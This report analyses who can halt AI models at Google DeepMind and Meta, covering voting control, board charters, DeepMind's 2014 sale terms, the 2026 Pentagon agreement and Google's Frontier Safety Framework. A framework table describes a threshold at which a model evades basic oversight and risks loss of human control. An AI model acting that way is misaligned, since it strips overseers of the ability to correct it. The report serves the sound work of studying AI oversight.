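# Tracing who can stop an AI model at Google DeepMind and Meta

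## What a control chain is and how outsiders reconstruct one

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups both build AI models inside companies that earn most of their money from other businesses. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, the listed company that also owns YouTube and a large cloud business. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An embedded lab is an AI developer that is a unit of a larger company with other businesses, and the larger company is its parent. Anthropic and OpenAI are standalone developers, meaning that building AI models is their main business and each has its own board.

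Halt authority is the power to stop the training, internal use or release of a model, or to withdraw it after release, against the wishes of those who want to go on. A team that drops a disappointing model when nobody objects is therefore not exercising halt authority. The control chain is the sequence of people and bodies that a decision about a model passes through, from the team that builds it to the final authority. When a lab is embedded in a larger company, the chain continues past the head of the lab to the parent's management, its board and whoever controls the shareholders' votes. Google's internal councils and Meta's named officers are somewhere in the middle. Outsiders have to reconstruct the chain from documents that the companies mostly wrote for other purposes.

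### Four powers

Much of what developers publish about stopping a model appears in their safety frameworks. These policies set out which model capabilities count as dangerous and what must happen when they appear. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

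Words like "oversight", "review" and "sign-off" can cover four different powers. The weakest is the power to advise, where the person who decides hears the body's view but may ignore it. A body with the power to approve must sign before a release goes ahead, but it may not have a veto, because a superior might sign in its place or replace a member who refuses. A body has the power to block only if its refusal holds even when more senior people want the release. The fourth power is to stop training or internal use, which applies in the months before anyone asks for a release. Someone who can only block a release cannot prevent the theft of a dangerous model or stop the company's own engineers from using it.

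METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks separates conditions for halting deployment from conditions for halting development. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, had both. Amazon's, Naver's and xAI's covered only deployment, Magic's and NVIDIA's covered only development, and Cohere's covered neither. Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions that METR compared.

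These counts concern conditions, which somebody has to apply. In the framework that METR examined, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and no mitigation worked, "we will stop development". This specifies when development should stop, but not who "we" are or whose view prevails if they disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

### Controllers, feedback and a veto that fails

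Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised a method for analysing such arrangements in aircraft, chemical plants and other systems where accidents can happen even when every component works. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when nobody keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies this model before anything has gone wrong. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, draws the safety control structure, asks how each control action could become unsafe, and then looks for what could cause it to.

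A controller is a person, group or device that can change what a process does, and a control action is the means of changing it. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the state of the process. The controller uses it to form a picture of the process, which Leveson calls the process model, and acts on that picture whether or not it is accurate. Controllers form a hierarchy in which, for example, a chief executive controls a lab's head, who controls the training team.

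A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when the system needs it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, an order to withdraw a model comes too late once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and other people have downloaded them.

In an invented lab, Ada trains the models, Ben runs the product side, and Carla, the safety officer, has a written right to veto any release. The lab forbids releasing a model that completes more than 20 of 100 dangerous hacking tasks. In March the test team runs the tasks on Ada's new model, which completes 12. The team sends the result to Ben, who passes it to Carla. Ada then trains the model for another six weeks to make it better at programming. When the test team repeats the tasks in May, the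 model completes 31. Ben has a launch date to keep and thinks the March result settled the matter, so he doesn't forward the new one. Carla checks her file, finds the March score of 12, and lets the release go ahead.

Carla's veto was valid the whole time, and nobody overruled her. An inspector who read only the lab's rulebook would have found a powerful safety officer. In Leveson's terms, the controller and the control action were both in place, but the feedback came through someone with an interest in the launch, so Carla's picture of the model was six weeks out of date. The lab could easily fix this by having the test team write to Carla directly and by voiding every test result after further training. Even then, her veto would cover only releases. If Ada's colleagues had been using the model to write code on the company's servers since April, Carla could have no control action to take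 even if she knew about it.

An analyst of a real lab therefore needs to know what the person at each link may order and how that person would find out that an order was necessary.

### Who holds the votes

Shareholders are at the top of both chains, but they do not approve models. They elect directors, the board chooses the chief executive, and the chief executive can overrule or dismiss almost anyone further down. Voting control therefore gives shareholders power over the people who can halt a model, but using that power takes longer than making a launch decision.

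Both companies have shares with unequal votes. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten; Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry none on the matters put to its annual meeting. In a company with *A* Class A and *B* Class B shares outstanding, a holder of *a* and *b* of them commands this fraction of the votes:

(*a* + 10*b*) / (*A* + 10*B*)

The share counts below, in millions, come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). A proxy statement is the document a listed company sends shareholders before they vote.

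| | Class A | Class B | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 6 April 2026 | 5,823.7 | 835.8 | 14,181.5 | 100% |
| Larry Page | 0 | 389.1 | 3,890.5 | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | 0.04 | 358.9 | 3,589.4 | 25.3% |
| Meta, 1 April 2026 | 2,196.0 | 342.4 | 5,619.8 | 100% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 0.6 | 341.8 | 3,418.9 | 60.8% |

Page and Brin, who founded Google, together hold 52.7% of the votes, so nobody can outvote them when they vote together. Neither has a majority alone. If they voted against each other and every share was voted, Page would need a little under half of the remaining votes to win, and Brin a little over half. Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, can win a vote at Meta without anyone else's support.

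All three owe this position to the ten-vote shares. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists a further 5.456 billion Class C shares, bringing the company's total to about 12.1 billion. The founders' voting shares make up about 6% of that total. Zuckerberg's make up 13.5% of Meta's Class A and Class B shares.

Zuckerberg could sell more shares than Page and Brin could before losing a voting majority. When a holder converts a Class B share to Class A and sells it, the holder loses ten votes and the company's total falls by nine. Zuckerberg would drop to half of the votes after selling about 111 million of his 342 million Class B shares this way, and Page and Brin would after selling about 71 million of their 748 million.

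Absent voters widen the gap at Meta further. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758.0 million Class A and 342.3 million Class B shares, with 5,181 million votes, were present or represented at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026. Only about 70,000 Class B shares were missing, so practically all of Zuckerberg's must have been included. They made up 66% of the votes at the meeting, so he would have won by nearly two to one even if everyone else had opposed him.

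Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive, so he holds three successive links in the chain. Under Nasdaq rules, Meta is a "controlled company" and does not need a majority of independent directors. It has chosen to have one anyway, and eleven of its twelve board nominees in 2026 counted as independent. Alphabet has a separate chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and chairman, John Hennessy, who is an independent director. Page and Brin are two of the board's ten members.

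The figures imply that Zuckerberg could vote out directors who tried to stop a model he wanted to release. They do not show who ordinarily makes such decisions at either company.

### What the board committees may do

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, and a charter sets out each committee's tasks. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* covers financial risk and the reliability of the company's infrastructure. The company's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter, which took effect in October 2025, covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Neither charter mentions AI. Both committees have the same three members, Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The risk committee may review, monitor and recommend, and may investigate any matter with full access to records and employees, but its charter gives it no stated power over a release.

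In the 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet's directors opposed a shareholder proposal on board oversight of AI, arguing that the full board is already responsible for AI's strategic, execution and human rights risks. The proposal failed, as did the nine other shareholder proposals that year. Alphabet also has an Executive Committee of Page, Brin and Pichai for "certain high-level business and strategic matters". Alphabet describes the committee as administrative, and it did not meet in 2025.

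Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) makes this board committee responsible for overseeing product compliance, and lists generative AI among the subjects covered, beside cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. The charter gives the committee much stronger powers over the privacy programme that Meta runs under a 2020 order of the US Federal Trade Commission. The committee may approve or reject management's choice of the employee who runs the programme and the outside assessor who checks it, and only a majority of the committee can remove either of them. The committee also meets the assessor each quarter without management present.

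Meta's lawyers know how to draft a power to block, with protection for the people who depend on it and a feedback link that bypasses management. They drafted one for privacy, under a regulator's order, but the charter has no equivalent for AI models. The board's other relevant committee reviews strategy and recommends how to balance growth against risk. Its charter, Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), mentions technology but not AI. Both charters also include a clause stating that they do not by themselves create legally binding obligations.

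The two boards depend mainly on management for information about the models. Alphabet describes board oversight as "enabled by management reporting processes", including an annual company-wide risk assessment. Meta's directors rely on regular reports from senior managers and the internal audit department, with outside advisers where appropriate. The directors are in Carla's position on a larger scale. If a lab's safety staff and its chief executive disagreed about a model, the directors might well hear the chief executive's version first, or only that version. Alphabet's risk charter does allow managers with authority over risk and compliance to speak to the committee in person at any time, but it is not public whether any of them has done so about a model.

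### Grading the evidence

Every link in a chain needs a label for the evidence behind it, because a written power, a power in use and a rumour of a power deserve different degrees of trust. Alphabet's risk committee illustrates all five labels. For one of them, the source is the attorney Mary Kohler, who writes in *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* that Alphabet pledged to create the committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance, in a proposed settlement with shareholders.

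| Evidence grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the company | A company document or a named executive describes the power | The committee may investigate any matter brought to it |
| Shown by a dated decision | Someone used the power on a known date | The board set up the committee in October 2025 |
| Reported by others | An outsider or an unnamed insider describes it | Alphabet pledged the committee in a settlement |
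| Inferred | It follows from documented facts, but no source states it | "Operational risks" include risks from Gemini models |
| Unknown | Public evidence does not settle it | What the committee discussed at its only meeting of 2025 |

A link in the chain is firm when the company has described the power and somebody has visibly used it. Both are needed because a stated power that has never been used may fail the first time someone tries to use it, and a single decision may have depended on who was involved that week.

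Outsiders can learn from a safety framework what conditions should trigger a halt and sometimes which body should judge whether they are met, but not whether anyone followed the procedure. Frameworks have gained some legal weight because California's Senate Bill 53, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers also publish a safety report with a model, which Meta calls a preparedness report, giving the risk tests and the reasons for the release. Because the company writes this report to accompany a release, it is weak evidence about any overruled objections from staff.

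Securities filings are the best source for shareholdings, offices and committees, because a company that misstates them to investors risks legal trouble. They rarely cover product decisions, and they are a poor guide to motive. In her letter in the 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy says the risk committee reflects the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and leaves out the settlement that Kohler describes. Companies also limit which of their statements they stand behind. Both proxy statements exclude the websites and reports they cite, and Meta adds that the aspirational goals in its reports are "not intended to be promises or guarantees".

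A company's filing can also contain other people's claims. In Alphabet's proxy statement, Vancity Investment Management, a shareholder arguing for a proposal, says that Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a Google platform, in October 2025 after a US senator accused the model of inventing criminal allegations about her. The claim therefore counts as reported by others, and Vancity does not say who ordered the removal.

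Court records can contain internal messages and sworn testimony that no company would volunteer. But the parties choose this material to win a case, and it may describe an organisation that has since changed. Executives' memos to staff are good evidence of who reports to whom from a given date, but weaker evidence of what happens when a subordinate refuses, because an executive announcing a new structure has little reason to raise the subject. Anonymous reporting is sometimes the only way to learn about a dispute inside a company. Readers cannot question the source or know what the source wanted, so such an account keeps the label "reported by others" until a document or a named witness supports it.

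All of these sources are biased towards events that became public. A release produces a safety report, a blog post and press coverage, while a model that somebody stopped during training may leave no public trace. So the absence of a known halt is weak evidence that nobody at a company can order one.

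## DeepMind's terms of independence, from the 2014 sale to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

Before DeepMind had built much of its technology, its founders tried to settle who could stop it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. According to later accounts, Google also agreed, as conditions of the sale, to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to have an ethics board oversee the most powerful systems. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense run Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

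Neither side has published the 2014 contract. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, calls the ban on military and weapons use an explicit promise, but he joined the lab long after the sale and did not witness it. An interview he quotes is better evidence. The interviewer told Hassabis that Hassabis had signed a contract barring military use, and asked whether he had compromised since. Hassabis, the person best placed to deny the condition, said he had not compromised and defended the company's later decisions without disputing that the contract had existed. The condition still keeps the grade "reported by others".

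### An ethics board without known members

The Economist's magazine 1843 published the fullest account of the ethics board in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) that DeepMind might create. Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, according to Futurism, which drew on the same article.

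On paper, this went further than a power to block releases. A board with sole control of a system could also stop its training and internal use, and Google's management could not have overruled the board without breaking the contract. But the board's control covered only AGI, so it had no effect until somebody declared that AGI had arrived, and it is not public who would have made that declaration. If a lab's models improve in small steps, there might never be a point at which everyone agrees that the clause applies.

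No decision by the 2014 board has become public. Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on it, and reports of its membership conflict. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This may have been a second board, or the founders may have lost control of the first. Either way, most of the reviewers described in 2021 worked for the company they might have to refuse. Nobody has said publicly whether the 2014 board was ever dissolved, or by whom.

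One safeguard from those years did operate in public: a panel of independent reviewers that DeepMind appointed in 2016 for its new health division. DeepMind had begun building Streams, an app for hospital staff, with the Royal Free NHS trust in London the year before. The reviewers could examine the division's work and publish what they found, which they did in 2017 and 2018, but they could not halt a product. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's own health business. The panel ended along with the division it had reviewed, without Google having to overrule it.

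### The attempt to become a separate entity

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get the lab its own legal structure, which would have made it harder to rearrange in this way. Singh wrote that the options they proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021.

In passages that Turner quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis said he had wanted safety to be "trustless", so that the safeguards would hold even if the two sides stopped trusting each other. In Turner's summary, the plan was to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused.

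A separate structure would have changed who had the final say. Google's managers can dissolve an internal committee or move its members to other jobs, but a separate company has directors with their own legal duties. How much protection that gives depends on who appoints the directors and who holds the shares. A partial spin-out could have left Google with most of the shares and the power to appoint most of the directors.

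The failed negotiation is still the best-documented event in DeepMind's early history with Google. Press reports date it, and the lab's head later confirmed on the record that he had sought such a structure and not obtained it. It shows that the parent company decided how much autonomy the lab would have, against the wishes of the lab's leaders. The negotiation did not concern a particular model, so it is evidence of who controls the structure and only indirectly of who could halt a release.

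Hassabis came to think that the plan had been mistaken. He told Mallaby that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to ...", and that anyone writing firm rules years ahead would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be present when safety questions came up. Turner replies that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with fewer outsiders watching and with shares and friendships at stake.

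Both objections have merit. A board can fail, as Hassabis feared, but it has members, a remit and sometimes minutes, so outsiders may be able to find out that it failed. Personal influence leaves them little to inspect. The public record would look the same whether Hassabis had privately talked Pichai out of a dangerous plan or had tried and failed.

### The 2023 merger

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind, and reported to Pichai.

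The 2023 merger with Google Brain gave Hassabis more staff, more computing power and responsibility for Gemini. Judging from the merged unit's structure, it probably also made the reported agreement on intellectual property hard to apply. A rule that Google may not take DeepMind's inventions means little when former Brain staff, who had always worked for Google, build the same model as former DeepMind staff. Neither company has said whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement lapsed in 2023 or still binds anyone. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title in August 2026.

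### The weapons pledge and its removal

Google adopted a military restriction in 2018, separate from the terms of the sale. At the time it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Staff protested, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). Google then published its AI Principles, which included a section headed "Applications we will not pursue" that covered weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

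The same year, DeepMind signed a public pledge against taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

Turner credits the principles with Google's decision in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. But Google's management had written them under pressure from staff and could rewrite them when the pressure eased. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new principles without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, described the replacement as a more general commitment to develop AI responsibly and within the law.

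Hassabis explained the change in the interview that Turner quotes, saying that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He added that the principles had not changed, since their core had always been that benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Turner calls the two positions incompatible, because Google had named things it would not do and then removed them from the list.

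Whichever of them is right about the word "principles", the change gave more power to whoever applies the rule. Under the list of banned uses, anyone at Google could compare a proposed contract with the list and object that it broke the rule. Now that the rule is to weigh benefits against harms, the result depends on who does the weighing, and no public source identifies that person for the Pentagon agreement.

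Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, said in an April 2025 interview that he knew Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI. If Hinton was right, Brin, one of the two men who together control Alphabet's votes, had either changed his mind or allowed the prohibitions to be dropped anyway.

### What Google agreed to in April 2026

Google already had a contract with the Pentagon, which in July 2025 signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to build AI prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon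 designated it a supply-chain risk.

In mid-April Google and the Pentagon were still discussing terms. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reports that the proposed language would have kept Gemini out of autonomous weapons unless a human was in the loop. On 27 April Google amended its existing contract to cover classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Information reported the news, citing a person familiar with the matter, and Reuters relayed it in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, among other work.

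In the version Turner quotes, the two sides agree that Gemini is not intended for, and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without adequate human control. Turner considers this wording non-binding because "should not" states a wish. Two other reported terms directly affect who can stop the model. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract also gives Google no veto over lawful government use of the technology, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

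If these reports are accurate, Google gave up its own power to block a particular use, so DeepMind could not have kept that power either. It is unknown whether Google may still withdraw Gemini from the classified networks altogether. The agreement itself is well established, because the Pentagon named Google among eight companies in an announcement on 1 May (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The evidence for its wording is weaker, because by September 2026 Biddle had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks but was still waiting for the government to hand over Google's.

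Google might also find it hard to know when to object. Its managers reassured staff that the company was only providing access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests to a model. A developer can normally scan these requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Gemini runs on servers inside the military's isolated network, in which case Google would see none of the requests. He has no document to prove it, but secrecy alone makes it unlikely that Google's staff could read what a commander types. In Leveson's terms, the company would have lost its feedback as well as its control action.

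Google defended the agreement as a contribution to national security. In a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies serving the government. A spokesperson added that the company still believed AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after the amendment. Walker is an executive of the parent company, so his role is consistent with the decision having been made above the lab, but does not prove that it was.

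### Where one employee was sent

Turner worked on AI safety research at DeepMind for more than two years and spent early 2026 trying to find someone who could stop the deal. His search began with a related complaint, about Google's sales to the US Department of Homeland Security, and turned to the Pentagon in late February. This is the sequence he describes:

| 2026 | Whom he approached | What happened |
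|---|---|---|
| February | Dean, about Homeland Security | Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud |
| February | Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian, by email | None of them replied |
| March | Google's lawyers, asking the company to support Anthropic in court | Google filed nothing |
| 17 March | Dean, over lunch, about a new review body | Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it |
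| 1 April | Hassabis, with a written proposal | Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it |
| April | The two policy staff | After a reminder, one sent him to subordinates, who expected an answer to take months |
| Later in April | The same two, with an offer to fly to London | Neither replied |

Turner learned late in the evening from a Signal group chat that Google had signed. He says the company never announced the deal internally. He resigned in June.

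Nobody in this account told Turner which person or committee would decide. Dean came closest by naming three people, the head of the lab, the head of the cloud business and the superior they share. Turner concluded that the decision was Pichai's, and his whole plan was to find someone whose threat to leave would change Pichai's mind. He also writes that Pichai signed the deal, but he cites no document for this, so Pichai's role is an inference from his position and from the route that Turner's complaints took.

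The managers he spoke to in March assured him that Google's leaders would not accept such terms, but they were wrong. Either they had no part in the decision, or the people who made it changed their minds within weeks. In both cases, a senior post at DeepMind does not seem to have come with reliable knowledge of what Google was about to sign.

The proposal that Hassabis passed on would have created a review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days and would advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private. A yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose whether they had overridden it. Turner included a right of appeal to Alphabet's board mainly to trade it away in negotiation. The body would have had far less control than the 2014 agreement had reportedly given to DeepMind's own board.

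His account has the weaknesses common to such accounts. He lost the argument and left in protest, and he only outlines private conversations, warning readers that they cannot check his descriptions. He knew of one senior person who worked against the deal, but other colleagues may have done so without telling him. Still, the account is signed and dated, and it includes details that do not help his case, such as Hassabis's prompt reply to a message that had skipped several layers of management.

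### A review that stopped a different project

Google has some internal procedure that can end military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg, citing records it had reviewed, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially told the government that it lacked "resourcing". Turner, who was campaigning inside the company at the time, writes as if he learned of the review from the press.

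The date of the withdrawal is known, but nobody has publicly identified the body that carried out the review. It may have been part of DeepMind, part of Google Cloud or above both. It is also unclear whether the reviewers had the power to block the entry or only gave advice that an executive accepted.

DeepMind has internal councils that review its models and research, but no public source shows that any of them reviewed the classified Pentagon agreement, before or after Google signed it. A council may have reviewed it privately, and the contract's classification gives Google an extra reason not to disclose that. DeepMind's formal part in the decision therefore remains graded "unknown".

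### Staff and shareholders try to intervene

Staff opposition had worked in 2018. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google for fear that it would pull out again, the New York Times reported in a passage that Turner quotes. One reason was that several Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter to Pichai opposing the deal. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places the letter after Google signed the contract. Turner, who signed the letter, dates it to the weekend before, and Fortune also reported in May that employees signed when news of the likely deal leaked. The earlier date is more plausible, and it means that Pichai had the objections before the contract was final. By the time Google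 signed the contract, the letter had more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

A few people resigned over the deal, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, also resigned over it in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). As far as anyone outside Google can tell, none of these departures changed the contract.

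On 5 June, shareholders voted on a related measure, Proposal 11, which asked Alphabet for a report on how gaps in its governance could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. More than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management, holding about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares (roughly 0.05% of the company), backed it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, also supported it. ICCR (2026), an association of faith-based investors, set out the sponsors' case, which cited Alphabet's services to military and border agencies.

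The proposal's main example was Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. In the text published by PRI, a network of institutional investors, the sponsors argued that Google had already accepted terms in that contract that limited its ability to restrict how the government used its technology. Zevin's Marcela Pinilla told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its technology and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

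Alphabet opposed the proposal, saying it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and disclosed enough about it. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens also opposed it, arguing that it singled out Israel. The proposal failed at a meeting where holders of 91.3% of the votes were represented, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Page and Brin together could have defeated it, and even if it had passed, it would have produced only a report and not affected the contract.

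In May 2026, a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan traces to the removal of the weapons pledge the year before. Google declined to recognise a union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides also disagreed about which staff the union should represent.

On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had passed the matter to "the HR and labor relations people". A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted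 in good faith from the start and had listened to staff on both sides.

If the unions win, British law will require Google to bargain with them, but only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects. The staff would still need Google's consent to bargain over military contracts.

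## Google's written procedure for releasing a Gemini model

The Pentagon agreement settled how one customer may use Gemini. Someone at Google must also decide whether to release each new Gemini model, and Google has published part of the procedure. The central document is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest in late July. Google's yearly reports, technical reports on individual models and web pages describe the people who apply the framework. Together, these sources show the decision chain as it stood in mid-2026, before an August reorganisation that also moved DeepMind's responsibility team.

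### What counts as dangerous

Google built the framework around critical capability levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Its researchers define each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable routes to a severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe and call for lighter measures.

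| Threshold | Type | A model reaches it when it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, level 1 | CCL | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | TCL | helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None set |
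| Cyber uplift, level 1 | CCL | helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation, level 1 (exploratory) | CCL | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
| AI research acceleration, level 1 | CCL | has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
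| AI research automation, level 1 | CCL | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None set |

The security levels follow a scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for protecting a model's weights from theft. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

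Google puts no number on "severe" or "significant", though its thresholds used to be more exact. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reached the cyber uplift threshold if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The threshold for speeding up AI research included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Both figures were gone by version 3.0. Google may have had good reason to drop them, since the cost of an attack that has not happened is hard to measure. But without them the result depends more on who is judging, and Google acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

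### From the first test to the approval

The procedure starts with a critical capability assessment, which Google carries out before first releasing a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. Staff run "early warning evaluations", tests built around particular threats. They try to give the model the software and computing power that outsiders are likely to add.

Google keeps training most models after their first release, and after each round staff check whether the model has become more capable. They repeat the full assessment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This rule covers Carla's situation in the invented lab, but it is looser than voiding every old result, because someone must first judge that the improvement matters.

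A footnote allows Google to skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

The next step depends on an alert threshold, which warns that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the alert was meant to trigger while a model was still at least three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective compute, away from the CCL. Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, algorithm quality and computing power. Later versions give no figure for this margin. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) places the alert thresholds "significantly below the actual CCLs", whereas the glossary of version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier".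 Google does not explain the difference, which might reflect a smaller margin or only a change of wording.

One alert is public. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 7 of 8 easy ones in a new test of hacking skills. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but had not reached the CCL, and that a model might reach it within months. In response, Google planned to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up work on safeguards.

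Staff write a response plan after estimating how close the model is to the CCL, with help from outside experts "as needed". Most plans apply safeguards. If the model still seems far from the CCL and its risks acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets the people who respond to an alert change the threshold that triggered it. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the plan, but version 3.1 does not. *Gemini 2.5* does not name who approved the cyber plan, although the older rule applied at the time.

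Google then applies two kinds of safeguards. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing abusers' accounts, limit what people can do with it. Staff assess the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, they also add a safety case, which is an argument, which others can check, that the severe risk is now acceptable.

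When assessing misuse risk, staff may consider what other companies already offer. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. This argument is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The last step is approval. Google may release a model that has reached any of the thresholds to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", but the framework never identifies this function.

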